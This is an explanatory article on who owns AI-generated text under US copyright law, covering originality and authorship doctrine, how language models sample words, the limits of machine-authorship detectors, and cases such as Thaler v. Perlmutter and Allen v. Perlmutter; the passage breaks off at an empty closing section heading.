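# Who owns AI-generated text: the US Copyright Office's position and the difficulty of detecting machine authorship

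## Copyright, authorship and how a language model writes

Copyright gives the author of a creative work the exclusive right to copy, adapt, distribute, perform and display it. In the United States, only works created by humans qualify. Federal courts have denied copyright to a picture that an AI system generated on its own, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026 (law firm Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026). The rule is harder to apply when a person and a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) both contributed to the wording. Ownership then depends on which parts the person wrote or controlled, and readers often can't tell that from the finished text. Detection programs estimate from the wording alone whether a machine wrote a text, but they make mistakes.

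Suppose a novelist gives a language model a one-page plot summary and asks for a chapter. The model returns 3,000 words, and the novelist rewrites a third of them and keeps the rest. The summary and request together are the prompt, the 3,000 words are the output, and the finished chapter, which combines human and machine wording, is a mixed text. The novelist probably owns part of it. Understanding why requires some knowledge of copyright law and of how the model produced the 2,000 words the novelist kept.

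### What copyright protects

The federal copyright statute, the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, protects "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression." The fixation requirement is easy to meet. An author fixes a work by capturing it in a form that lasts long enough for other people to read or copy it. A saved file qualifies, but an unrecorded improvised speech does not, and neither do words held for an instant in a computer's memory. A file of pure model output is as stable as a file of a novelist's prose, so fixation doesn't distinguish them.

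The legal meaning of originality is weaker than the everyday one. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), a dispute over telephone books. Rural, a Kansas telephone company, published an alphabetical directory of its subscribers. Feist, which published directories covering larger areas, asked to license the listings. Rural refused, and Feist used them anyway. Its directory reproduced 1,309 of Rural's listings exactly, including four for people Rural had invented to catch copiers.

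Feist won even though it had plainly copied Rural's listings. The Court held that a work is original if its author created it independently and it has at least a minimal degree of creativity. Names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, which nobody creates. A compiler can still claim copyright in the selection, coordination and arrangement of facts if those choices are creative, but Rural had listed everyone in alphabetical order, as every telephone company did. The Court also rejected the older "sweat of the brow" theory, under which some lower courts had granted copyright as a reward for the labor of collecting information. By the same logic, a novelist who spends hours prompting a model for a better draft does not earn copyright through that labor alone.

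But the threshold is very low. The Court said that "even a slight amount" of creativity is enough, and according to the House committee notes printed with the statute, originality does not require novelty, ingenuity or aesthetic merit. To show that a work can be original without being novel, the Court imagined two poets who, unaware of each other, compose identical poems. Both poems are original because each poet wrote independently, and each poet can hold a copyright.

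Even in an original work, copyright protects only the expression, meaning its particular words and structure. Section 102(b) of the statute leaves ideas, methods and discoveries free for everyone to use. In *Feist*, the Court gave the example of President Ford's autobiography. Other writers could repeat its historical facts, but Ford could stop them from copying his descriptions of public figures. Similarly, anyone may write a book on the premise in the novelist's summary, but the sentences that describe it there are protected. A detailed sequence of scenes falls somewhere between idea and expression, so lawyers can argue about how much of it is protected.

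Copyright can also cover only part of a text. Under *Feist*, it protects only the components that are original to the author, and section 103 of the statute applies the same limit to works that build on existing material. The novelist can therefore have a good claim to some paragraphs of the chapter and no claim to the ones next to them.

### Author, owner and registrant

In law, the author of a book, its owner and the person who registered its copyright can be three different people, though everyday speech treats them as one. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Community for Creative Non-Violence et al. v. Reid* (1989) shows how. A group that campaigned against homelessness planned a modern Nativity scene, with a homeless family huddled on a steam grate. Its members chose the title, told the sculptor, James Earl Reid, that homeless people tended to recline on the grates for warmth, and insisted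 on a shopping cart where he had proposed suitcases or shopping bags. Reid made the figures. Nobody mentioned copyright until the two sides fell out, and then each filed a copyright registration for the sculpture in its own name.

The Court said that the author is generally "the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression." The main exception is the work made for hire, where the law treats an employer as the author of what an employee creates as part of the job. The group argued that it had controlled Reid's work closely enough to count as his employer. The Court disagreed because Reid was a skilled independent contractor with his own tools and studio, but it left in place a lower court's order to examine whether he and the group were joint authors.

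The group's position looks much like the novelist's. Both supplied a concept and some directions, and someone or something else turned the concept into a finished work. But Reid was a person, so he could be the author.

Copyright initially belongs to the author, who can sell it, license it or leave it by will. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics* explains that a transfer of exclusive rights generally needs a signed document. Buying a copy of a work does not transfer its copyright, so a collector who buys a novelist's manuscript cannot print an edition from it.

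Copyright exists automatically from the moment a work is fixed. When the Copyright Office registers a work, it records somebody's claim to the copyright but does not create the right, as the two certificates for one statue suggest. Registration is voluntary, but the owner of a US work needs a registration, or a refusal, before suing anyone for infringement.

### How a model picks words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, usually a whole word and sometimes part of one. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical model's vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text written so far. The software then draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

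*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a toy example with only three candidate next words. After "The dog chased," the model assigns "cat" a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099. Two separate runs would pick the same word only about half the time (0.659² + 0.242² + 0.099² ≈ 0.50). If the odds of agreement were the same at every step, two runs would agree for ten words in a row about once in a thousand tries.

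If a language model always picks the most likely token, the result is flat text that falls into loops such as "I see I see," according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Drawing from the whole vocabulary instead risks picking implausible tokens. If these together hold just 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token passage is nearly certain to include at least one, and the model then continues the text as though it belonged there. Developers therefore tend to exclude the least likely tokens. One common method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90 or 95% and draws only from those. After an opening like "The story begins with," that set is large, since a story can begin with almost anything.

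A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and high ones spread it more evenly. In one demonstration, *LLMbench* (2026) ran a literary prompt at a range of temperatures. At zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, the model wrote 456 words with a lexical diversity (a measure of how varied the vocabulary is) of 48%. At 2.0, it wrote 382 words with a diversity of 61%.

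The same prompt can therefore produce many different texts. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts to two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that almost every run gave a new answer at a temperature of 0.7. At zero temperature, which should remove the variation, about 24% of GPT-4o mini's runs and 9% of Llama's still produced distinct outputs. The remaining variation seems to arise because servers process many users' requests in batches, and the makeup of a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. *GYROval* (2026) recounts a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 zero-temperature runs on a large model produced 80 different completions. When the test used software whose results don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

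Someone using an ordinary chatbot usually can't control the temperature or the batching, so the same prompt can produce different text. If a novelist submits the same summary twice, the chatbot returns two chapters with much the same plot but different sentences. In copyright terms, the chapters share ideas but differ in much of their expression.

### Surprisal and the two error rates

The same probabilities can serve to examine a text that already exists. Feed a chapter to a model and, at each word, read off the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the word's surprisal, a quantity that *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) traces to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948:

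surprisal = −log(probability of the word, given the words before it)

With natural logarithms, "cat" in the example above has a surprisal of 0.42, "ball" 1.42 and "car" 2.31. A word that was certain to come next scores 0, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. The average surprisal of a passage measures how predictable its wording was to the model that scored it. A different model would give somewhat different scores.

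If the novelist changes "cat" to "car," the surprisal at that word rises from 0.42 to 2.31. Some detectors start from roughly the idea that low surprisal suggests a machine and high surprisal suggests a person. Each word shifts the odds only a little, and no single word can prove who wrote it, because the model itself writes "car" one time in ten and plenty of people would have written "cat."

Detectors therefore make errors, and two rates describe how often. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector labels machine-written, and the detection rate is the share of machine-written texts that it catches. If a detector flags 20 of 1,000 human-written stories and 900 of 1,000 machine-written ones, its false positive rate is 2% and its detection rate is 90%. The chance that a flagged story came from a machine also depends on what share of the tested stories were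 machine-written, so neither rate gives that chance by itself. Both definitions assume that a text is entirely human-written or entirely machine-written, so they don't fit the novelist's chapter, which is a mix of the two.

### Three questions about one chapter

"Is this AI-written?" can mean where the words came from, who made the creative decisions, or who may license the film rights. The answers often differ, even within the novelist's chapter.

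| Text | Did a machine produce these words? | Did a person determine the expression? | Who holds the rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third that the novelist rewrote | No | Yes | The novelist, unless a contract moved them |
| The two-thirds that the novelist left alone | Yes | Doubtful: the summary set the plot but not the sentences | Nobody, if no person determined the expression |
| A paragraph by the novelist that a model returned with only the spelling corrected | Yes | Yes | The novelist |
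| A report that an employee wrote on the job, without AI | No | Yes | The employer |

Detectors test only whether a machine produced the words, while US copyright depends on who determined the expression. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), concluded that copyright can protect AI output "only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements." The novelist is still the author of the spelling-corrected paragraph, even though a model produced every word of it.

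The Supreme Court has used the example of two poets who independently write identical poems. If one of the poets were a language model, only the human's poem would have a copyright. No detector could tell the poems apart by their wording, however accurate it became, because they differ only in how they were written.

Who holds the rights depends partly on contracts. A novelist who uses a language model to write part of a chapter may have assigned the rights in the book to a publisher before starting it. That contract can transfer whatever copyright the novelist has in the chapter, but it cannot create copyright in the sentences that have no human author.

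## Why a machine cannot be the author, and who owns what it writes

The leading US case on machine authorship concerns a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built the AI system that made it, the Creativity Machine, and applied to register the picture with the Copyright Office on May 19, 2019. He named the Creativity Machine as the author and himself as the owner, and he described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine." Because of those entries, the courts had to decide only whether a machine could be an author, not how much a person must contribute.

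### Thaler v. Perlmutter

The Office refused the application because "a human being did not create the work," according to *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit's decision on the later appeal. Thaler twice asked the Office to reconsider. Both times he agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but argued that the rule requiring it was unconstitutional and unsupported by any statute or case. The refusal had cited an 1884 Supreme Court decision about photographs, and he complained that the Office was relying on opinions "from the Gilded Age." In his second request he added that he owned the picture as a work made for hire. The Office's Review Board issued its final refusal in February 2022, noting among other things that he had no contract with the Creativity Machine.

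Thaler then sued Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office. In 2023 a federal district court sided with the Office and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright." Thaler argued in court for the first time that he had instructed and directed the machine, so the picture had a human author. The court held that he had raised this argument too late, because it was reviewing the Office's decision on the record he had given the Office, and he had spent years telling the Office that the machine worked alone.

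The D.C. Circuit affirmed on March 18, 2025. The Copyright Act does not define "author," so the court inferred the meaning from its other provisions. A copyright belongs to its author from the moment of creation, so an author must be able to own property. The copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When an author dies, the surviving spouse and children inherit the power to cancel certain old transfers of the copyright. An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Machines have no lifespan comparable to a person's, and no heirs, signatures or intentions. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as equipment that people own and repair.

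The court admitted that each of these provisions proves little on its own. Many authors have no children. In the nineteenth century, married women could be authors even though the law barred them from owning their copyrights, which weakens the argument about property. The court based its claim on the statute as a whole. If "machine" replaced "author" throughout, the Act would refer to a machine's widow and a machine's nationality.

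The court also inferred from history that Congress had accepted the Copyright Office's view that an author must be human. The Office had written that rule into its registration manual in 1973, and Congress used the word "author" without redefining it when it passed the current Act in 1976. The court found further support in the work of a commission that Congress set up in 1974 to study copyright and computers. The commission compared a computer to a camera or a typewriter, "capable of doing only what it is directed to do."

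That description hardly fits a language model, which chooses its words partly at random. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) suggested that the commission's view of computers may no longer be accurate. The commission also published its report in 1978, two years after the Act passed, although the court pointed out that no member had proposed computers as authors in the meetings held before the Act's passage. Neither problem prevented the court from relying on the report, because the court was asking what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, and a mistaken or outdated view of computers can still be good evidence of that.

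Thaler reasonably objected that companies have no widows either, yet the Act lets a company be the author of a work made for hire. The court answered that under the Act an employer is "considered the author," and that Congress chose the word "considered" with care. The work-made-for-hire provision passes rights from a human employee to the employer, so without the human there are no rights to pass on. The district court had similarly said that the provision presupposes an existing interest. So it didn't matter whether the Creativity Machine could count as Thaler's employee.

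The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, as the Copyright Office had argued, because it found that the statute does. It also did not decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler the author. The district court had found that he gave up that argument in proceedings before the Office, and his appeal challenged the finding in a single sentence. The judges did say that people can hold copyright in works they make with AI, as long as the author is a human, such as "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence." They did not decide how much of the work AI can do before that person stops being its author, calling the question "neither here nor there" in a case where the application named only a machine.

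### What the Supreme Court's refusal settled

Thaler asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They declined on May 12, 2025, and none had requested a vote. Thaler then asked the Supreme Court, in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, whether copyright can cover works that an AI system outputs "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person." This question was broader than the one his application had raised, because a novelist who types a one-line request and publishes the result has arguably made no "direct, traditional" contribution, even though the machine did not act alone.

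People on both sides of the debate wanted the Supreme Court to clarify the law, but the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, recommended against taking the case, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). The Court declined to hear it on March 2, 2026, without comment.

When the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, it does not rule on whether the lower court was right. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) describes the D.C. Circuit's opinion as still standing but not addressed by the Supreme Court. Thaler's loss on this application is final. The opinion binds the federal trial court in Washington, but appeals courts elsewhere could still disagree. In practice, the rule applies nationwide because the Copyright Office uses it for every application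 it receives.

The refusal leaves open the question of works in which a person claims a creative role, which is the issue in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a suit filed in Colorado in 2024. Congress could also still change the rule by amending the statute, since the D.C. Circuit relied only on the statute. But an amendment would not be enough if the Office is right that the Constitution also requires a human author.

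### Earlier cases: spirits and a monkey

Courts had faced claims about nonhuman authors before Thaler's. The case closest to machine-written text was the Ninth Circuit's *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), which concerned a religious work called the Urantia Book. Both sides believed that celestial beings had delivered the text through a psychiatrist's patient in Chicago. A group of followers put questions to the beings, and the answers became the papers that make up the book. Kristen Maaherra, a longtime reader, copied the entire text onto computer disks and gave them away. When the foundation that published the book sued her, she admitted the copying but argued that the book had no copyright because no human had created it.

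The court accepted her principle but still ruled against her. It declined to investigate whether the book had a divine origin. It said copyright law was not meant to protect "creations of divine beings," so the book needed "some element of human creativity." The court found enough of it in the followers' questions, which had shaped the structure and order of the papers. The followers therefore had a copyright in the selection and arrangement of the revelations, and they had passed that copyright on to the foundation. It did not cover a single revelation on its own, which the court compared to a fact that anyone may copy. By analogy, somebody who built a book out of a chatbot's answers to carefully chosen questions might be able to stop a rival from copying the whole book, but not from copying one answer.

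Six years later, the foundation lost a case that raised the same questions, *Michael Foundation, Inc. v. Urantia Foundation* (10th Cir. 2003), against a rival publisher that had reprinted 76 of the book's 196 papers. This time the parties agreed that the patient had composed the text. The patient's heirs had never renewed the copyright, so the foundation's renewal was valid only if the book was a collection of separate works or if the followers had commissioned it. A jury rejected both theories after hearing that the followers published the papers exactly as received, apart from corrections to spelling and capitalization. The appeals court upheld the verdict and agreed that the followers' role was "little more than a reaction to an already ongoing process of creation."

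The two decisions don't strictly conflict, since the second depended on old renewal rules and is not binding precedent. But both concerned the same text. The courts reached different results because the parties told them different things about how people had made the book, which nobody could have determined by reading it.

The best-known dispute over nonhuman authorship involved a monkey. In 2011, a crested macaque in Indonesia allegedly took several pictures of himself with a camera that the photographer David Slater had left unattended. Slater published them, and the animal rights group PETA sued him on the monkey's behalf. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because animals can sue under a federal statute only if Congress plainly says so, and in the Copyright Act it hadn't. PETA objected that companies can sue without express permission, and the court replied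 that humans form and own companies. The court added that words in the Act such as "children" and "widow" imply humanity, an argument the D.C. Circuit later extended to machines.

Summaries often overstate what these cases decided. In the Ninth Circuit, the foundation won its argument that the Urantia Book was copyrightable, and the monkey lost because he could not sue. The court never decided whether Slater owned the pictures. Yet the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) reports the court as holding that copyright could not protect the spirits' text or the monkey's photographs, though the Office acknowledges the Urantia ruling in a footnote. The D.C. Circuit was more careful, saying that the Ninth Circuit had "strongly implied" a human authorship requirement. It credited only the Seventh Circuit, in 2011, with squarely holding that authors must be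 human.

### Four candidates for the copyright

Suppose the novelist types "Write me a ghost story" into a chatbot and publishes the result without changing a word. The copyright could belong to the model, its developer, the novelist or nobody.

The model is the easiest potential owner to rule out. It cannot be an author under *Thaler*, and it cannot acquire a copyright from someone else because it has no legal capacity to own anything.

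The developer can own a copyright in the software, but that gives it no obvious claim to the story. Its engineers did not choose the sentences and will probably never see them. If a computer is like a typewriter, as the congressional commission thought, the developer has no more claim to the story than a typewriter company has to a novel. Ryan Abbott, Thaler's lawyer, proposed to the Copyright Office that the law presume the owner of an AI system to be the author of whatever the system generates. US law contains no such presumption. If it did, a company that runs a commercial chatbot could own the copyright in an enormous number of texts that its customers requested.

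The novelist is a better candidate because no one else had anything to do with this particular story. But asking for a ghost story supplies an idea, and the Office holds that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over how that idea is expressed. *Thaler* does little to help choose between the developer and the user, because Thaler was both and no court ruled on his claim in either role.

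That leaves nobody who owns the story, so it is in the public domain, and anyone may reprint, translate or film it. The novelist can still sell copies, since selling a text doesn't require a copyright in it, but a competitor can sell the same story for less.

### What the providers' terms transfer

Some AI companies' terms sound more generous. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* tell users that they "own the Output" and add, "We hereby assign to you all our right, title, and interest, if any." OpenAI's *Business Terms* contain the same assignment. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks platforms' terms, the French company Mistral AI also says that users "own all Output" and assigns them "all right, title, and interest, if any, in and to Output".

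The words "if any" mean that neither company claims to have a copyright in the output. Each promises to transfer whatever rights it has, and a text with no human author has no US copyright to transfer.

Both clauses also apply only "as between" the user and the company. They are still useful, because under them OpenAI should not later demand a share of the novelist's royalties. But a contract generally binds only the people who made it, and a website that copies the ghost story never agreed to OpenAI's terms. To stop the website, the novelist would need a copyright, which can be enforced against strangers.

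OpenAI also warns that output may not be unique and that the assignment does not cover what other users receive. Two customers could get similar ghost stories, and each would own their copy as far as OpenAI is concerned, but neither could use that ownership to stop the other from publishing.

### Should Congress create a new right?

Some people think the law should protect machine output. When the Copyright Office asked for comments on AI in 2023, it received more than 10,000, and about half addressed whether copyright should cover such material. The vast majority of those commenters thought existing law was adequate. The minority argued that protection would encourage people to produce more works, which would benefit the public. Others worried about investment. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub warned that uncertainty about protection undermines the commercial viability of works made with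 AI tools. The Knot Worldwide, a wedding-planning company, thought the United States might fall behind in developing AI, and another commenter predicted that creative industries would move to countries with friendlier rules.

One proposal was a separate right, outside copyright, with its own rules on who owns the output and for how long. Congress has created such rights before, for semiconductor chip layouts in 1984 and boat hull designs in 1998. A separate right might avoid the question of whether the Constitution lets a machine be an "author."

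The Office was unconvinced by this argument. Copyright rewards people for creating, and several commenters, including Google, observed that software needs no reward. That is true, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the people who pay to run the software do respond to incentives. A group led by the law professor Xiyin Tang argued more persuasively that copyright lets authors recover the cost of work that others could copy cheaply, and that there is little to recover when generating a text costs almost nothing. The AI company Hugging Face added that "very little to no innovation in generative AI" comes from hopes of owning the output. The Office noted that AI developers already have patents, trade secrets and copyright in their software, and that the technology had spread quickly without any new right. That is fairly strong evidence that developers don't need one, but weaker evidence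 about a publisher deciding whether to spend heavily on a machine-written book that anyone could copy.

The Office's other concern was that machine output would crowd out human authors. It cited Universal Music Group's complaint that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks threatened to dilute musicians' royalties. The Office reasoned that writers will write less if they can't earn a living, and that extra protection for machine output would worsen the problem. But those tracks appeared without extra protection, so withholding it evidently does not prevent machine output on a large scale. Free machine text might even undercut human writers more than protected text would, because publishers could use it without paying anyone. The Office's argument is therefore a stronger reason not to add incentives for machine output than to expect current law to protect human authors.

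On foreign competition, the Office replied that no large gap between countries' laws had clearly emerged, and that the United States had to follow its own Constitution regardless. It had more sympathy for people who wanted legal certainty, but it doubted that Congress could draw a much clearer line. Whether a person is the author of an AI-assisted text depends on how that person made it, and Congress cannot decide that in advance by statute.

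## Whether prompting makes someone the author

A request for a ghost story is an easy case, because it contains almost nothing that could appear in the story. Many people write prompts of several hundred words, read the result, then revise the prompt and run it again, sometimes for days. The U.S. Copyright Office maintains that this doesn't give them authorship of the output either. Its January 2025 report concluded that prompts alone don't give users sufficient control, "based on the functioning of current generally available technology."

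### The Office's argument

The argument builds on the rule that copyright protects expression, not ideas. A prompt describes what the user wants, and the AI system produces one of many possible versions of it. According to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025), the Office thinks that prompts convey "unprotectible ideas" and that users don't control how the system handles them. The Office tried some systems itself and pointed out that identical prompts can produce different outputs, which is also true of language models.

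The Copyright Office acknowledged that highly detailed prompts "could contain the user's desired expressive elements," but said that at present they do not control what the system does with those elements, according to IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). A user may therefore have a complete picture in mind, describe it at length and still not be the author of the picture the system produces. According to Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025), this is even clearer when the system rewrites the user's prompt internally.

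Finally, the Office considers someone who repeatedly revises a prompt to have accepted the system's version, not authored it, however many attempts it takes. In a passage that the National Law Review quotes, the Office describes this as "re-rolling" the dice. The user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them.

The dice comparison is only partly right, because revising a prompt changes the odds of each result and rolling a die again does not. If the novelist adds that the ghost story takes place in a lighthouse, nearly every new draft will have a lighthouse in it. The Office can reply that a lighthouse is just another idea and that the model still determines the sentences describing it. That reply gets weaker as the novelist's additions specify more of the actual wording.

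### A cat and a poem

The Office illustrated its argument with a picture it generated. The prompt described a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe, with further instructions for lighting and style. The picture included the cat, glasses and pipe, but not the highly detailed wood environment that was also in the prompt. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* lists details that the prompt did not specify: the cat's breed, coloring, size, pose and facial expression, the clothes beneath its robe, and an incongruous human hand.

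The picture plainly shows that its prompt left gaps, but one example can't show that every prompt must. The picture also doesn't show that the user contributed nothing, since the cat and the pipe came from the prompt. To reach that conclusion, the Office needs its earlier point that a cat smoking a pipe is an idea, which any illustrator may draw.

The Office gave an equivalent example for text earlier, in its March 2023 registration guidance, which considered the prompt "write a poem about copyright law in the style of William Shakespeare." It repeated the example in its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The output might be recognizable as a poem, mention copyright and sound like Shakespeare, but the system would determine its rhymes, its structure and the wording of every line. A user who asked for a sonnet in Shakespeare's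 usual rhyme scheme would decide the rhyming pattern too, but that would do little to support a claim of authorship, because anyone may use the rhyme scheme and the system would still determine the words.

But the Office's evidence is weaker for text than for images. In the same brief, the Office argued that a written description of a complex image will "inevitably fail to describe important elements." That is true of images, since no paragraph can specify every fold in a robe. But a text prompt and its output are both made of words, so a user who cares about a particular line can type it into the prompt.

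### Commissioning and dictating

The Office compares prompting to commissioning a painting. A collector who gives an artist general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one is not the painter. Courts have also ruled against clients who gave more specific directions. In *S.O.S., Inc. v. Payday, Inc.* (1989), a woman had told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data. The Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author, because she had written none of the code. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder also lost, although he had given a contractor a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and had approved the finished drawings.

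In those cases, though, somebody else was the author, and treating the client as the author would have come at the expense of the programmers or the contractor. Nobody loses out in that way when a chatbot writes a chapter, so perhaps courts should be more generous to the only human involved. The existing cases give little support for this. In its 2011 decision on human authorship, the Seventh Circuit denied copyright to an artist who had planted a wildflower garden, even though no other person had a competing claim.

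Someone who directs another party's work can be its author if the directions leave that party nothing to decide. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man assembled a series of maps and took them to a printing firm, which combined them into one. He directed the work in specific detail, and the firm did not change its substance. The Third Circuit held that he could be the author, just as novelists can own the copyright in their books without running the presses. The court limited this to cases where the other party's work is "rote or mechanical transcription."

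A novelist who types an entire chapter into a chatbot and asks it to correct the quotation marks already owned the chapter. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that authors keep their rights in their own work when it is "perceptible" in an output. If the novelist types 90 sentences and asks the model to add ten, the novelist owns only the 90. So someone whose prompt specifies nearly every sentence word for word owns nearly all of the text.

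The difficult case is a prompt that specifies the content of every sentence but not the wording. Suppose it says that Anna puts down her cup, tells Tom without looking at him that her train leaves at six, and doesn't answer when he asks whether she has packed the blue coat. The model has little left to choose except the words. Choosing them is still more than rote transcription, and *S.O.S.* suggests that detailed instructions are not enough to make the prompter the author.

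The novelist still has another argument, because copyright in fiction can extend beyond the exact words to "the actual concrete elements that make up the total sequence of events," a phrase the National Law Review quotes from *Berkic v. Crichton* (1985). If the prompt for a whole chapter is as specific as the lines about Anna, the sequence may be the novelist's own expression, and it remains in the model's version. The novelist might then be able to stop a rival from copying the chapter's incidents in order, but not from reusing an isolated sentence. This argument comes from disputes between human writers, and a court might not extend it to prompts.

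By this reasoning, a prompt's length matters less than how much of its expression appears in the output. Researchers have begun trying to measure this.

### Allen's 624 prompts

*Allen v. Perlmutter* is about a picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, that Jason Allen made in 2022 with the AI image generator Midjourney. It won first prize at the Colorado State Fair, in a category for digital art and digitally manipulated photography, according to Mondaq's *It Is Striking, It Is Award-Winning, Is It Entitled to Copyright Protection?* Allen applied to register it that September, naming himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI. But the prize had made national news, so the Office knew he had used Midjourney and asked him how.

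Allen replied that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four images, and he could pick one and ask for variations on it. Once he had an image he liked, he retouched it in Photoshop and increased its resolution with other software. He said his prompts covered things like the subject, tone, colors, composition and era, but he wouldn't disclose their wording. He thought doing so could be like "explaining a magic trick."

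The Office offered to consider registering Allen's own changes to the image if he disclaimed the part that Midjourney had generated. He refused, and the Office rejected his application in December 2022 and his two requests for reconsideration in 2023. He sued on September 26, 2024. Allen asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in August 2025, and the Office did the same in January 2026.

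Allen's motion relies heavily on the low threshold for creativity in *Feist*, the telephone book case. He argued that nobody could call his picture "garden variety" when it "literally won a state art competition," as quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025). The Office answered that Allen had not created most of the picture, and that it had never found the picture uncreative. The Office's argument is stronger, because *Feist* requires a work to be creative and also to originate with the person claiming it. A prize is evidence only of creativity, since someone could win one with another person's painting.

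Allen has a more serious complaint about the Office's test, which asks whether a human or a machine conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship." When he sued, no federal court had used that phrase in a copyright decision, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jason Allen v. Shira Perlmutter complaint* (2024). The phrase comes from a remark about computers in the 1965 annual report of the Register of Copyrights, the head of the Office, which Allen dismisses in his motion as "musings." The Office replied that the phrase merely restates what the Supreme Court has said about authors, including in the dispute over the Nativity sculpture. That reply is mostly fair, but the Office also said that an author must "conceive and execute" the expression. Taken literally, this requirement would exclude the man with the maps, whose claim the Office had cited with approval in the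 same brief.

### Cameras

Allen relies mainly on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, the 1884 decision on photographs that the Office had cited against Thaler. Napoleon Sarony had taken a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and a company that copied it argued that photographs are mechanical reproductions with no author. The Supreme Court sided with Sarony because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and suggested the expression on Wilde's face. Allen argues that he used Midjourney as Sarony used a camera, and that his choices of scene and tone correspond to Sarony's.

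Nobody in the case thinks that using a machine disqualifies an author. The U.S. Copyright Office says only that Allen's account contains nothing like Sarony's arrangements. Sarony decided how the draperies hung, while Allen did not claim to have specified how many people were in his picture, what dresses they wore or where the light came from.

A holiday snapshot is a more awkward comparison for the Office than a studio portrait, because a tourist who presses a button once will usually get a copyright, whereas Allen got none in the generated image after 624 attempts. The Office replies that a photographer owns only what the photographer contributed. On that view, a tourist who photographs a cathedral owns the framing and the angle but not the cathedral's appearance. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a television film had restaged a photographer's picture of a father carrying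 his daughter piggyback. The First Circuit held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church behind them.

That explains why the tourist gets some copyright protection, but not much. It doesn't fully explain why Allen gets none, since some of his 624 prompts may have dictated details that appear in the picture. But he kept the prompts secret, so neither the Office nor the court can identify any such details.

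### Chance and adoption

Allen also argued, correctly, that "accidental, luck-based creation has a long history of protectability." A painter who flings paint at a canvas can't predict where every drop will land, but the painting can still be copyrightable. The Office agreed that randomness does not prevent registration, but it treated the randomness as evidence of how little the user had decided. The record included twelve images that Midjourney had made from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher," all green ceramic owls that differed in shape, shade and eye color. The painter's splashes come from the painter's own movements, while Midjourney turns random visual noise into a picture.

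The owls are good evidence about three-word prompts. A longer prompt would narrow the range of results, but the Office's files can't show how far Allen's prompts narrowed it.

Allen's fallback argument is that an artist can adopt an accident. In *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), the Second Circuit upheld copyrights in engravings of old paintings. The court said that bad eyesight or a clap of thunder might cause an engraver to make an unintended variation, and that he could then "adopt it as his and copyright it." Allen reads this as allowing artists to adopt outcomes entirely outside their control.

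The Office objected that the remark was not necessary to the decision and concerned an engraver's own slips. The Office's 2025 report calls the theory "authorship by adoption." The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as roughly the same as claiming copyright in a work one finds. Allen himself concedes in his motion that picking a shell on the beach may not make someone its owner.

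Both sides are stretching a remark in *Bell* about small accidents. If a novelist's phone changes "storm" to "stork" and the novelist builds the scene around a stork, *Bell* suggests that the accident doesn't endanger the copyright, because the novelist is writing everything else. It gives much less support to someone claiming copyright in a whole chapter produced by accident.

### What the Colorado court could decide

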